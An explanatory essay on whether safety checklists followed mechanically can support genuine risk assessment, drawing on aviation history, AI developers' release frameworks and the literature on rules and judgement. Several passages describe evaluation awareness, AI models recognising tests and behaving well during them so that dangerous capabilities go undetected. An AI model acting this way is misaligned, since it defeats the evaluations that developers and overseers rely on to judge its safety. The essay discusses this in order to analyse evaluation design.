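# Can safety checklists followed mechanically support genuine risk assessment?

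## What safety checklists are and what it means to follow one mechanically

A safety checklist is a fixed list of things people must do or confirm before an activity may go ahead. Airline crews run one before every takeoff, and many surgical teams run one before the first incision. Companies that develop advanced AI models have adopted written procedures based on the same idea, though these are longer and less settled. Staff work through them before training or releasing a model that might, for example, help someone build a biological weapon.

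Safety checklists are attractive because they do not depend on anyone's memory or mood, and an outsider can check whether staff followed them. But people have long suspected that staff can complete every item and learn nothing about the danger. Genuine risk assessment is an inquiry into what could go wrong and how likely it is, and its findings could change the decision. People disagree about whether following a checklist step by step can amount to that kind of inquiry, partly because they use the terms loosely.

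### The aviation checklist

Histories of the checklist usually begin with the crash of the Boeing Model 299 at Wright Field in Dayton, Ohio, on October 30, 1935. The U.S. Army was evaluating the four-engined bomber, which had outclassed its rivals. The aircraft took off, pitched up, stalled and fell back onto the field, where it burst into flames. Major Ployer Hill, who was flying it for the first time, and Leslie Tower, Boeing's chief test pilot, died of their injuries.

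According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), the investigating board of officers ruled out structural failure and engine trouble. It blamed a lock on the controls, above all on the elevator, the hinged tail surface that raises or lowers the nose. With the elevator locked slightly upward, the takeoff run would have felt normal because the wheels limited how far the nose could rise. Once the plane was in the air, nothing limited the rise, and the force on the elevator, which grew with the square of the airspeed, kept pushing the nose up until the wings stalled. When the pilot pushed the control column forward, he moved only the small trim tabs, which made matters worse. The board thought it unlikely that any pilot would discover the lock in time.

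The reason the lock was still on is less certain than the popular story suggests. Schamel's *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About* reports a finding of pilot error, but the board left open whether nobody had tried to release the lock, the pilot had pressed the handle only part of the way, or the mechanism had failed. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* quotes a survivor, apparently the co-pilot, Lieutenant Donald Putt, who recalled that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls. He also said that crews had previously locked the control surfaces with a piece of wood and a red streamer, whereas the new bomber had internal locks. If he was right, the new design removed a reminder that anyone walking around the aircraft could see.

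The Army bought a small batch of the bombers anyway, and its pilots drew up four checklists, for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing. Twelve of the aircraft then flew 1.8 million miles without a serious accident. Schamel credits careful planning and rigorous training as well as the lists, so the mileage alone cannot show how much the lists contributed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) describes several precursors from before 1935, including a British squadron's notes on the Bristol Fighter from 1918 and a set of 33 rules for American flying fields from 1919. Most of these relied on pilots memorizing them. After the crash, using a written list in the cockpit gradually became normal practice.

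Crews run such a list in one of two ways. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA (Degani and Wiener, 1990), calls them the do-list and challenge-response. With a do-list, one pilot reads out an item, such as the flaps, and the other sets it and announces the new setting. With challenge-response, the crew first sets up the aircraft from memory and practice. One pilot then reads out the critical items, and both verify that each control is where it should be. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* calls these methods Read-Do and Do-Confirm, respectively. Do-Confirm gives a crew two chances to get an item right, once in the set-up and once in the check, whereas with Read-Do an item skipped because of an interruption can easily go unnoticed, since there is no second check.

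Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list. Degani and Wiener compared two airlines that both flew the Boeing 757. Between engine start and takeoff, one required its pilots to check 50 items and the other 13. Choosing those items took judgement, which means deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it. The pilots at each airline were following a judgement that other people had made.

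### How an AI developer decides on a release

Before a crew flies an airliner, engineers know most of the ways it can fail. Nobody knows a new AI model that well, so the developer's procedure has to start with working out what the dangers are.

Most large developers set out their procedure in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what safeguards it requires. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies differ in detail, but release decisions tend to follow a common series of steps.

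Staff first work with specialists, in fields such as virology or computer security, to write out how a model could contribute to severe harm. The industry calls this threat modelling. METR found that the most common scenarios were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Nine of METR's twelve policies had thresholds of this kind. They are usually part of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place or pause work until they are.

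An evaluation protocol is a written procedure for testing what an AI model can or will do. Protocols vary widely in how much effort they take and what they can reveal. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes several approaches. The least demanding compares the model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe enough. A more demanding approach looks for bottlenecks. For example, if experts believe that novices fail at weapons work because they lack laboratory skill, testers check whether the model can make up for that lack. Testers can also simulate a long stretch of an attack, give only some novices access to the model, and measure how much more often the assisted group succeeds. The Forum says analysts have to combine the scores with expert judgement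 and context before drawing conclusions about risk.

A further difficulty is that, unlike an aircraft's elevator lock, an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

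If the model has reached a threshold, or if staff cannot rule that out, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, and testers try to get around them. Some frameworks prescribe the safeguards for each threshold, while others require a second assessment, this time of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

Reviewers then read the results, and someone with authority signs off. For instance, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a process in which an internal advisory group reviewed a report on capabilities and another on safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the final decision.

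A reviewer may want a safety case as well as results: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The objective it sketches is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

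A framework covers all of a company's advanced models, while a safety case covers a single system in a particular setting. A developer can comply with its framework by doing what the framework requires, but in a safety case it must also explain why compliance keeps the risk acceptable, including why the thresholds are set where they are. Buhl and colleagues state that a safety case is not a checklist of best practices. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say safety cases give false assurance.

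### Four meanings of "mechanical"

Following a checklist mechanically means carrying out the steps as written, without judging whether they fit the case at hand. People who call a procedure mechanical may be objecting to that or to something narrower, since the word has at least four meanings.

A procedure is *fixed* when someone has set the steps in advance and the people who carry them out do not choose among them. Nearly every checklist is mechanical in this sense, which is the least worrying one, since a crew can work through a fixed list with full attention.

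People following a checklist can be *unthinking*, going through the steps without understanding or attention. Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit with 42 airline crews on 72 flights and often saw this. Pilots often gave the correct response as soon as they heard the item, without looking at the control. One flight engineer ran the list from memory for the whole trip, with his card stuck in a crack at the edge of his panel. Many of the pilots they interviewed admitted that they had at some time looked at a control that was in the wrong position and thought they saw it in the right one.

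A checklist's wording can be *exact*, leaving no room for interpretation. METR notes that the developers xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility. One of Microsoft's thresholds depends on whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to a person of medium skill, and two careful assessors could disagree about that. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a more exact threshold, which a model crosses if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This leaves assessors less to disagree about, although someone still has to choose the challenges.

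The verdict can also be *automatic*, meaning that the results determine the decision without further deliberation. An if-then commitment with a numerical trigger comes close to this. OpenAI's 2025 process did not, because its leaders could weigh the advisory group's recommendation before deciding.

A procedure can have one of these properties without the others, so showing that it is mechanical in one way proves little about the rest. A careful crew that checks for locked controls follows a fixed list with an exact criterion and an automatic result, since it won't take off with a locked elevator, but the crew is still paying attention. An AI developer might hire experts to spend weeks probing a model with great ingenuity, then let a numerical rule decide the release. The decision is automatic even though the testing took careful thought. A committee with no written procedure can approve one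 release after another out of habit, which is unthinking but not fixed, exact or automatic.

### What a procedure produces

Completing a procedure can produce a record that people carried out the steps, a verdict such as "release" or "wait", and a change in what the people responsible believe about the danger. These three results are easy to confuse.

Records help managers and regulators with quality control, which Degani and Wiener count among the purposes of a cockpit checklist, and they help investigators find out who did what. But a record can be complete even when nobody has learned anything. How much people should learn from a test or review depends on its probative value, which is how far it should change their belief about whether the system is safe.

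An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model could help a novice make a weapon. The model passes a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The chance that a model is dangerous and passes is 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.010, and the chance that it is harmless and passes is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. Given the pass, the probability of danger is therefore 0.010 divided by 0.865, or about 1.2 percent. If the test caught only 10 percent of dangerous models, the same calculation would give about 9.5 percent, barely below the original 10 percent. The form would show the same pass and the same verdict in both cases.

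An assessment is genuine only if its findings could have changed the decision. A review that ended in approval can meet this test if the reviewers could realistically have found something that would have led to a delay, stronger safeguards or cancellation. A review fails the test if the company had already announced the launch date and nobody would have moved it. The findings must also provide some evidence about the risk, since even a coin toss can change a decision.

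The pilot's checklist is an awkward case because its findings can stop a flight, even though the pilots using it don't work out what could go wrong. The people who wrote the list did that earlier, and the crew applies their assessment. This works well as long as the aircraft and its hazards stay the same.

### A six-item release checklist

An invented AI developer might compress its whole release procedure into six lines:

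1. The team has listed the hazards.
2. Testers have run the dangerous-capability tests.
3. The results fall below the threshold.
4. Testers have attacked the safeguards.
5. The team has consulted an outside reviewer.
6. A named officer signs.

This is a Do-Confirm list, which the team uses to confirm weeks of work at the end. Every item is fixed. Item 3 can also be exact, if the threshold is a number, and it comes closest to giving an automatic verdict. Item 5 leaves much to discretion, because the team can consult a reviewer and still ignore the reply.

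Suppose two teams tick all six lines. The hasty team copied its hazards from the previous model's form, tested an early version of the new model, gave its attackers an afternoon, and wrote to the reviewer after setting the launch date. The careful team based its hazards on what the new model could do and added one that nobody had listed before. It tested the version it meant to release, let the attackers continue until they found no more ways through, and waited for the reviewer's answer before setting a date. The completed forms are identical, but only the careful team's checks could have changed its decision.

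What to do about the hasty team depends on which of three positions one takes. Defenders of fixed procedures hold that people assess risk better by consistently following good rules than by trusting their own discretion, so the developer should write a tighter list. Their strongest opponents hold that someone must always judge whether a rule fits the case, and that even a tighter list can't remove that need. Others hold that a procedure should structure judgement without replacing it. In structured professional judgement, for example, an assessor must consider a fixed list of factors but uses judgement to reach the final rating.

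## The case for following fixed procedures

A developer that gives the hasty team a tighter checklist assumes that people who follow good rules do at least as well as people who use their discretion. Psychologists have tested that assumption for about a century, mostly on questions where someone could later check the answer, such as which parolees would offend again and which students would do well. Their results are the best evidence that defenders of fixed procedures have. The defenders also make arguments that don't depend on those results, based on the limits of memory, how teams divide up work, and how pressure affects discretion.

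### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders whom Illinois had released on parole. For each one he went through what was in effect a checklist of 21 facts, such as age, crime and previous record, and counted those that experts considered favourable. A high count predicted that parole would succeed.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered research of this sort in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and concluded that it strongly favoured the formulas. He considered only how people combine information once it has been collected. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of doing this. With the clinical method, a person thinks the case over, sometimes with colleagues,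 and reaches a view. With the mechanical method, an equation or other explicit procedure determines the answer. Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) give the example of a psychologist who uses the clinical method and gets the impression that a client may be suicidal. If she instead entered the client's details in a table of known risks, any colleague with the same details and table would get the same answer.

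A parole board or an admissions committee also uses the "clinical" method, since the term does not refer to hospitals here. "Mechanical" in Meehl's sense means only that the verdict is automatic.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), for many years the largest test of the two methods, pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared them. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinical predictions were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. The two methods were about equally accurate in the rest. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage even when the judges were more experienced.

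An average advantage of 10 percent is modest, and many of the comparisons were near ties. But even a near tie challenges the view that weighing up a case takes an expert, since a formula takes almost no effort to apply and gives the same answer every time.

### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

Surprisingly, researchers have found that a formula built to imitate an expert usually predicts better than the expert. Dawes (1979) describes the method in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Researchers give a judge a set of cases, each described by a few numbers, and record the judge's predictions. They then work out the weights that come closest to reproducing those predictions from the numbers, and use the weighted formula in place of the judge.

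In one of five studies whose results Dawes presented together, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, including test scores, college grades and peer ratings. The students' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Formulas built to imitate the students' predictions averaged 0.50, and each formula was more accurate than the student it imitated.

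| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
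| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The usual explanation is that the formula is consistent. A judge may weigh grades heavily for one applicant and barely for the next because she is tired or distracted by something else in the file. The formula applies her usual weights every time. Suppose that predictions made with those weights would correlate 0.50 with the outcome, and that her deviations from them are unrelated to the outcome but vary as much as those predictions do. Her actual predictions would then correlate 0.50 × √½, or about 0.35, with the outcome. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is close to the one in the Illinois study.

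Dawes saw that the experts' wisdom didn't fully explain why the formulas worked. He and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 formulas for each study with random weights, keeping only the direction of each measure (higher test scores always counted in a student's favour). On average these did about as well as the formulas that imitated the judges, and equal weights did better than either, so the judges' particular weights added little. This is partly because quite different weights produce similar rankings. For example, if two measures X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

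There was one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the formulas that imitated them. Lewis Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and found that 72 percent of the formulas beat the loan officers they imitated. The dispute seems to matter little, because a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

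Experts are still needed, because somebody has to know to look at assets and liabilities. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it, and he cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, that shows both. Doctors examined biopsies, scored a number of features and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but their feature scores did predict survival when a statistical formula combined them.

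The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from such results that experts making high-stakes judgements should sometimes ignore most of the evidence and use a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out. An AI developer that took this advice would still need virologists and security specialists to score a model, but it would stop asking a committee to turn the scores into a general impression of safety.

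The low correlations in the table are a reason for caution. A university dean, told that a formula's correlation with later ratings was 0.4 and the admissions committee's was 0.2, replied that twice nothing is nothing. Dawes answered that explaining 16 percent of the variation is better than explaining 4 percent, and that the rest may be impossible to predict. That is a good answer for admissions, where the department has places to fill and only needs to rank the applicants. Dawes defends correlation as a measure by arguing that most social choices are comparative. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to know whether it is safe enough, and a method can rank ten models correctly even when all ten are too dangerous.

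### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to the formulas. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a probability of 0.90 that a professor will go to the cinema on a given night, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the sociologist's sample.

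Everyone agrees that the sociologist should override the formula here, but they disagree about how often real cases are like this one. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no verdict in 80 cases out of 100, and a reviewer reverses ten of its verdicts. If she chooses those ten no better than chance, she will spoil about eight correct verdicts and repair two, so accuracy falls from 80 percent to 74. She improves on the formula only if more than half of the verdicts she reverses are wrong, when only one in five is wrong overall. A feeling that an applicant is special rarely meets that standard, but a broken leg easily does, because anyone can confirm it and it all but settles whether the professor will go out.

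People also notice a formula's mistakes more readily than their own. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, though as far as he knew no clinician had ever done better. He adds that making an exception for one person can harm another. A committee that admits a student with a low score because of some special talent turns away someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

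This reply works when most cases resemble the ones that the formula's designers studied. New AI models may not, because each can differ from its predecessors in ways that no earlier test recorded. Broken legs, meaning decisive facts that the formula leaves out, could therefore be common. Evaluation awareness is a plausible example, since good evidence of it can make reassuring scores worthless. Defenders of fixed procedures can and should add an item about it to the checklist, but they can do so only after somebody has noticed the problem.

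### Predicting what has never happened

Researchers could compare formulas with experts because they knew the outcomes, but there are no observed AI catastrophes to use for such a comparison. Without cases, there is also no basis for fitting a formula's weights. Dawes notes that fitted weights do not beat equal weights until there are 15 or 20 observed cases for every measure.

He advises using equal weights in such situations. These don't have to be fitted to outcome data and require only a sound choice of measures and the right direction for each. In one example, he subtracted how often couples fought from how often they made love, and the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells this example and, as a caution about measurement, adds that one woman in a later study decided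 to get divorced after comparing her two totals.

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would be more likely to stop an attacker. Opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries, and both sides found ballistics experts to support them. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve. The policymakers' criteria were stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, and the researchers asked the ballistics experts only to rate bullets on these. The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it.

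The Denver case shows that a fixed procedure can improve a decision without any record of past results. But the equal weights probably contributed little. As Dawes observes in a footnote, all but eight bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet, so any weights would have picked one of the eight. The improvement seems to have come from treating what people wanted and what each bullet did as separate questions.

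Adding up scores also works best when each measure is related to the outcome in the same direction, whatever the other scores are. Dangerous abilities may not fit this pattern. Knowledge of virology may matter little in a model that cannot guide someone through laboratory work, and a great deal in one that can. Simple addition would hide this difference, and without data on outcomes nobody would discover the error.

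The same shortage of outcomes also weakens the case for handing the decision back to experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Collins, in *Expertise*, says that chess meets the first condition but picking stocks does not, because the price already reflects what the public knows. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide, because people without skill do not know what they are missing.

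On Kahneman and Klein's account, no one has had the chance to develop an intuition for which AI models will cause catastrophes, so even a distinguished reviewer's strong feeling that a release is fine deserves little weight. This supports fixed procedures, but they also think a formula needs a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, and AI developers lack both.

The two conditions also apply task by task, because a person can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. Someone who attacks a model's safeguards finds out within minutes whether an attack worked, and after hundreds of attempts may have a good sense of where the weak points are. A developer would be wise to trust that person's hunches about where to probe next but distrust their hunches about whether the model is safe to release.

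### Memory and attention

In *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), the surgeon Atul Gawande separates failures that happen because nobody knows enough from failures that happen because people do not use what they know. He argues that the second problem has grown as medicine has become more complicated. Experts forget routine steps when something urgent has their attention, and they skip steps they remember because skipping them has never caused trouble before. Gawande describes a hospital where nurses watched doctors insert central lines, which are tubes that run into a large vein. With more than a third of the patients, the doctors left out at least one of five standard precautions that they already knew to take, such as washing their hands.

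AI developers can make the same mistake. The hasty team presumably knew not to rely on tests of an early version, but perhaps that version was ready first and nobody repeated the tests on a later one. A form with a line for the exact version tested would probably have revealed the problem, and the line would have taken a minute to fill in.

The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead gave a more general reason for making work routine. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), he attacked the maxim that people should always think about what they are doing. Writing about mathematical notation, he argued that civilization advances by "extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about them." He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which are limited in number and should be saved for decisive moments. A schoolchild who multiplies 47 by 36 on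 paper uses a routine to do what once took ingenuity, and has attention left for the problem the calculation is meant to solve.

If Whitehead is right, a release team with a good list can spend less effort remembering what to check and more on results that look strange. But his example, multiplication, suits routine better than most checklists do, because anyone who follows the rules gets the correct product, even without paying much attention. A pilot who answers "set" without looking at the flaps is also following a routine, and Degani and Wiener often saw crews do this. Reading a gauge or judging whether a test result makes sense takes attention each time.

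So the argument supports fixed procedures far more strongly than it supports following them unthinkingly. A list can spare people the work of deciding what to check next, but they still have to do the checking. The attention they save will only help if the team has the time and authority to use it. If a developer introduces a form and then halves the review time, the team loses that benefit.

### Inquiry by a group

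For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched sailors on a US Navy ship work out its position as it steamed close to land. The team got the right answer while working in much the way critics of checklists often complain about, in which everyone does their part and nobody thinks about the danger as a whole.

In each round of the routine, a sailor on each side of the ship pointed a telescopic sight at a landmark, such as a lighthouse. On a signal, each read off the landmark's bearing, meaning its direction from the ship. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log and passed them to a plotter, who drew a line on the chart from each landmark along its bearing. The ship had to be on every line, so it had to be where the lines crossed. The plotter then projected where the ship would be a few minutes later and chose landmarks for the next round, and the team began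 again.

The team normally took bearings on three landmarks. The three lines seldom met at a single point, so they left a small triangle on the chart. If the triangle was large, someone had probably misread a bearing or sighted the wrong landmark, so the crew could detect a mistake without anyone having seen it happen.

The sailors at the sights did not need to know where the ship was or how to read the chart. Hutchins argued that the team, together with its instruments and records, could do things that no member could do alone, and that describing each sailor's thinking would leave out much of how the team found the ship's position. The work also meets the test for genuine assessment, because nobody knew the ship's position in advance, the bearings were evidence of it, and the officers would change course if the lines showed the ship heading for shallow water. An organization has therefore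 not necessarily failed to assess a risk just because most of its members only followed instructions.

A developer could arrange its tests on the same principle. Three teams might estimate how much a model could help a novice make a weapon, each using a different approach described by the Frontier Model Forum. No team would need to know the others' results. A coordinator would compare the three estimates and, if they differed widely, hold the release until someone could explain why.

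The first limit of the comparison is that the navigators had a plotter. He did not take the bearings, but he looked at the whole chart and was responsible for reading all the findings together. His role made the navigators' routine work, and it is missing from a release process in which each team files its own form and nobody compares them.

The navigators could also rely on geometry, which guarantees that correct bearings give the right position, and on landmarks that don't change when someone observes them. AI developers have no comparable theory linking test scores to harm. A model that recognizes tests might behave well for all three teams, so their estimates would agree but all be wrong.

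Hutchins also watched the crew cope when the ship's main compass failed on the way into harbour. The sailors had to correct every bearing by hand, and they divided the arithmetic in different ways until they settled into an efficient arrangement that nobody had planned. Hutchins took this as evidence that a group can solve a problem before any of its members understands the solution. It is also evidence that the standard routine was no longer enough and the crew had to depart from it.

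### Rules under pressure

The arguments so far depend on people wanting to find the danger. In a company with a launch date, some people may strongly prefer not to find it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained how a rule can help in such cases in *Playing by the Rules* (1991).

Schauer gives the example of a restaurant that bans dogs to keep diners from being disturbed. The ban fits that purpose imperfectly, since it keeps out quiet dogs and lets in noisy people. A waiter could instead judge whether each dog was likely to disturb anyone, but then the ban would not affect his decisions. For Schauer, people treat something as a rule only when they give it weight even in cases where following it does not serve its purpose. Anyone who adopts a rule has therefore accepted some wrong results in advance.

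Following a fixed procedure can still be worthwhile even if it sometimes gives the wrong result, because people would also make mistakes if they could decide freely. The person best placed to declare a release exceptional is often someone whose bonus or reputation depends on it. She may be sincere, but if confidence is as poor a guide as Kahneman and Klein found, a real exception and a convenient one will feel much the same to her. If she has no authority to waive the rule, she doesn't have to judge which it is. If-then commitments rest partly on this reasoning, since a developer makes them before it knows which model will reach the threshold or how much a delay will cost.

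Schauer saw that this leaves the people under the rule in an uncomfortable position. A company's board may reasonably forbid exceptions because it expects staff to misjudge them, and an engineer may reasonably believe, perhaps correctly, that her case is an exception. The board cannot let her act on that belief without also letting every colleague who is equally sure but mistaken do the same.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compared laws that set their content in advance, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, with laws that leave it to be decided after someone acts, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. A rule usually takes more effort to write because someone has to work out the answer beforehand. A standard usually takes more effort to apply because drivers have to guess what it requires and a court has to decide each case. In a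 hypothetical example, a developer needs 200 hours to write a detailed release rule and 5 to apply it to each model, or 20 hours to write a broad standard and 50 to apply it to each model. Both approaches take 220 hours for four models, and the rule takes less time for five or more.

Kaplow's analysis therefore favours rules for situations that come up often and in much the same form, and standards for rare and varied ones, where people might write a detailed rule and never use it. A developer faces both kinds of situation. It checks many times a year which version of a model it has tested, so a rule for that check will soon be worth the effort of writing it. An unfamiliar danger may come up once, in a form that nobody wrote a rule for. If models change fast enough, the developer may also have to rewrite its rules before it has used them four times.

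The argument from pressure also supports rules that forbid release above a threshold score much better than rules that guarantee release below it. Commercial pressure mostly favours release. The first kind of rule counteracts that pressure, while the second adds to it, because a team that wants to launch can keep adjusting its tests until the score is low enough. The sensible rule is therefore one-sided, so that failing a test always stops a release but passing never requires one. A reviewer who notices a decisive fact that the tests missed can then still stop the release, but nobody may cite such a fact as a reason to go ahead. Under this rule a company will sometimes hold back a safe model. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a mistaken release would be than a mistaken delay, and for the severe harms that safety frameworks cover, the difference could be enormous.

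## The case that no rule can do the judging

A one-sided rule stops a release whenever a model fails a test, but somebody still has to decide whether the model failed. A model that solves 18 of 100 tasks scores below a 20 percent limit, but whether it passed depends on whether those were the right tasks and whether the testers gave it a fair try at them. The developer can write rules about that too, but somebody then has to apply those rules.

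Several philosophers have argued that we can't always use another rule to decide how a rule applies, so at some point a person must simply judge. Others argue that anyone who works through a list without wanting to know the answer isn't investigating anything, even if every step fits the case. Critics of checklists often treat these as one argument, but a developer could fix one problem without fixing the other.

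### Kant on applying rules

In the "Analytic of Principles" in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant distinguished understanding, which supplies rules, from judgement, the ability to tell whether a particular thing falls under a rule. A doctor may know that patients with a certain disease need a certain drug, but she still has to judge whether this patient has it.

Kant argued that any general instructions logic gave for applying rules would also be rules, which people would need judgement to apply. Suppose the doctor's textbook adds that a patient has the disease if the rash is widespread. She must then decide whether this rash is widespread. If the textbook defines "widespread" as covering more than a third of the skin, she must still decide whether the faint pink at the edges counts as rash. Each new rule reduces the judgement she needs but doesn't eliminate it.

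Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instruction. A doctor, judge or ruler may know many excellent rules, and even teach them well, yet apply them badly for lack of talent or of enough examples and practice. Kant thought examples sharpen judgement, but he warned that they seldom fit a rule exactly and get people used to treating rules as formulas. The hasty team made roughly this mistake when it copied its hazards from the previous model's form, using an example of a hazard analysis as if it were the analysis for the new model.

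Kant's claim about talent is weaker than his argument about rules, and doesn't follow from it. He offered no evidence that teaching can't improve judgement, and a developer that believed him would have trouble deciding whom to hire, since recognizing good judgement also takes judgement. He limited the argument about rules to general logic, which ignores what the rules are about, and he thought that mathematics and one branch of philosophy could specify in advance the cases their rules apply to. Tests of AI models aren't exempt, because a tester, like the doctor, has to look at the world to find out whether the rule applies.

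### The Tortoise's notebook

Kant's doctor is unsure whether her patient falls under the rule. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined a character who has no such doubt and still doesn't reach the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, best known for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, wrote the piece as a conversation about a scrap of Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
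- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and it challenges Achilles to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C once he has written it in his notebook. But it can accept all three and still not accept Z, unless it also grants that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D, and then has to add E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps.

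Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* drew no response in his lifetime, but philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic, according to Abeles and Moktefi's 2017 introduction of the same title. Carroll stated no moral. On a common reading, a person has to draw the conclusion, and adding another sentence to the page can't replace that step. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, took the general lesson to be that no set of explicit precepts can sum up a human activity.

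Carroll's story shows less about judgement than Kant's argument does. A computer can easily go from A and B to Z without working out what an unusual case calls for. The step only requires someone or something to act on the rule. In a release decision, people are most likely to fail to do so when the result is unwelcome. Managers may agree that a failed test stops a release, agree that the model failed, and release it anyway. Another rule telling them to obey the first wouldn't help, just as writing more premises in his notebook didn't help Achilles. The company needs somebody with the power to stop the release, or software that won't ship a model without a passing result.

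### The pupil who added two

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who, unlike the obstinate Tortoise, sincerely tries to follow a rule and still goes wrong. A teacher has taught him to continue series of numbers and tested him up to 1,000. When she asks him to keep adding 2 past 1,000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, and he replies that he went on in the same way. He seems to have understood the order as adding 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000, and so on.

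The tests could not have revealed the misunderstanding, because his answers up to 1,000 fit both rules. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit the formula 2n for n = 1, 2 and 3. They also fit 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), which gives 14 as the next number instead of 8.

The teacher might protest that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000, but she didn't think of every step in an infinite series when she gave the order. If she explains that he should skip one number each time, he can misunderstand that just as he misunderstood the order. Wittgenstein's paradox is that no rule could determine what anyone should do, because every action agrees with the rule on some interpretation.

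Staff at an AI developer could be in the pupil's position. They might all agree on whether each of five earlier models could "significantly help" a novice make a weapon, then disagree about the sixth, while each sincerely believes they are applying the phrase as before.

### Running the regress on a threshold

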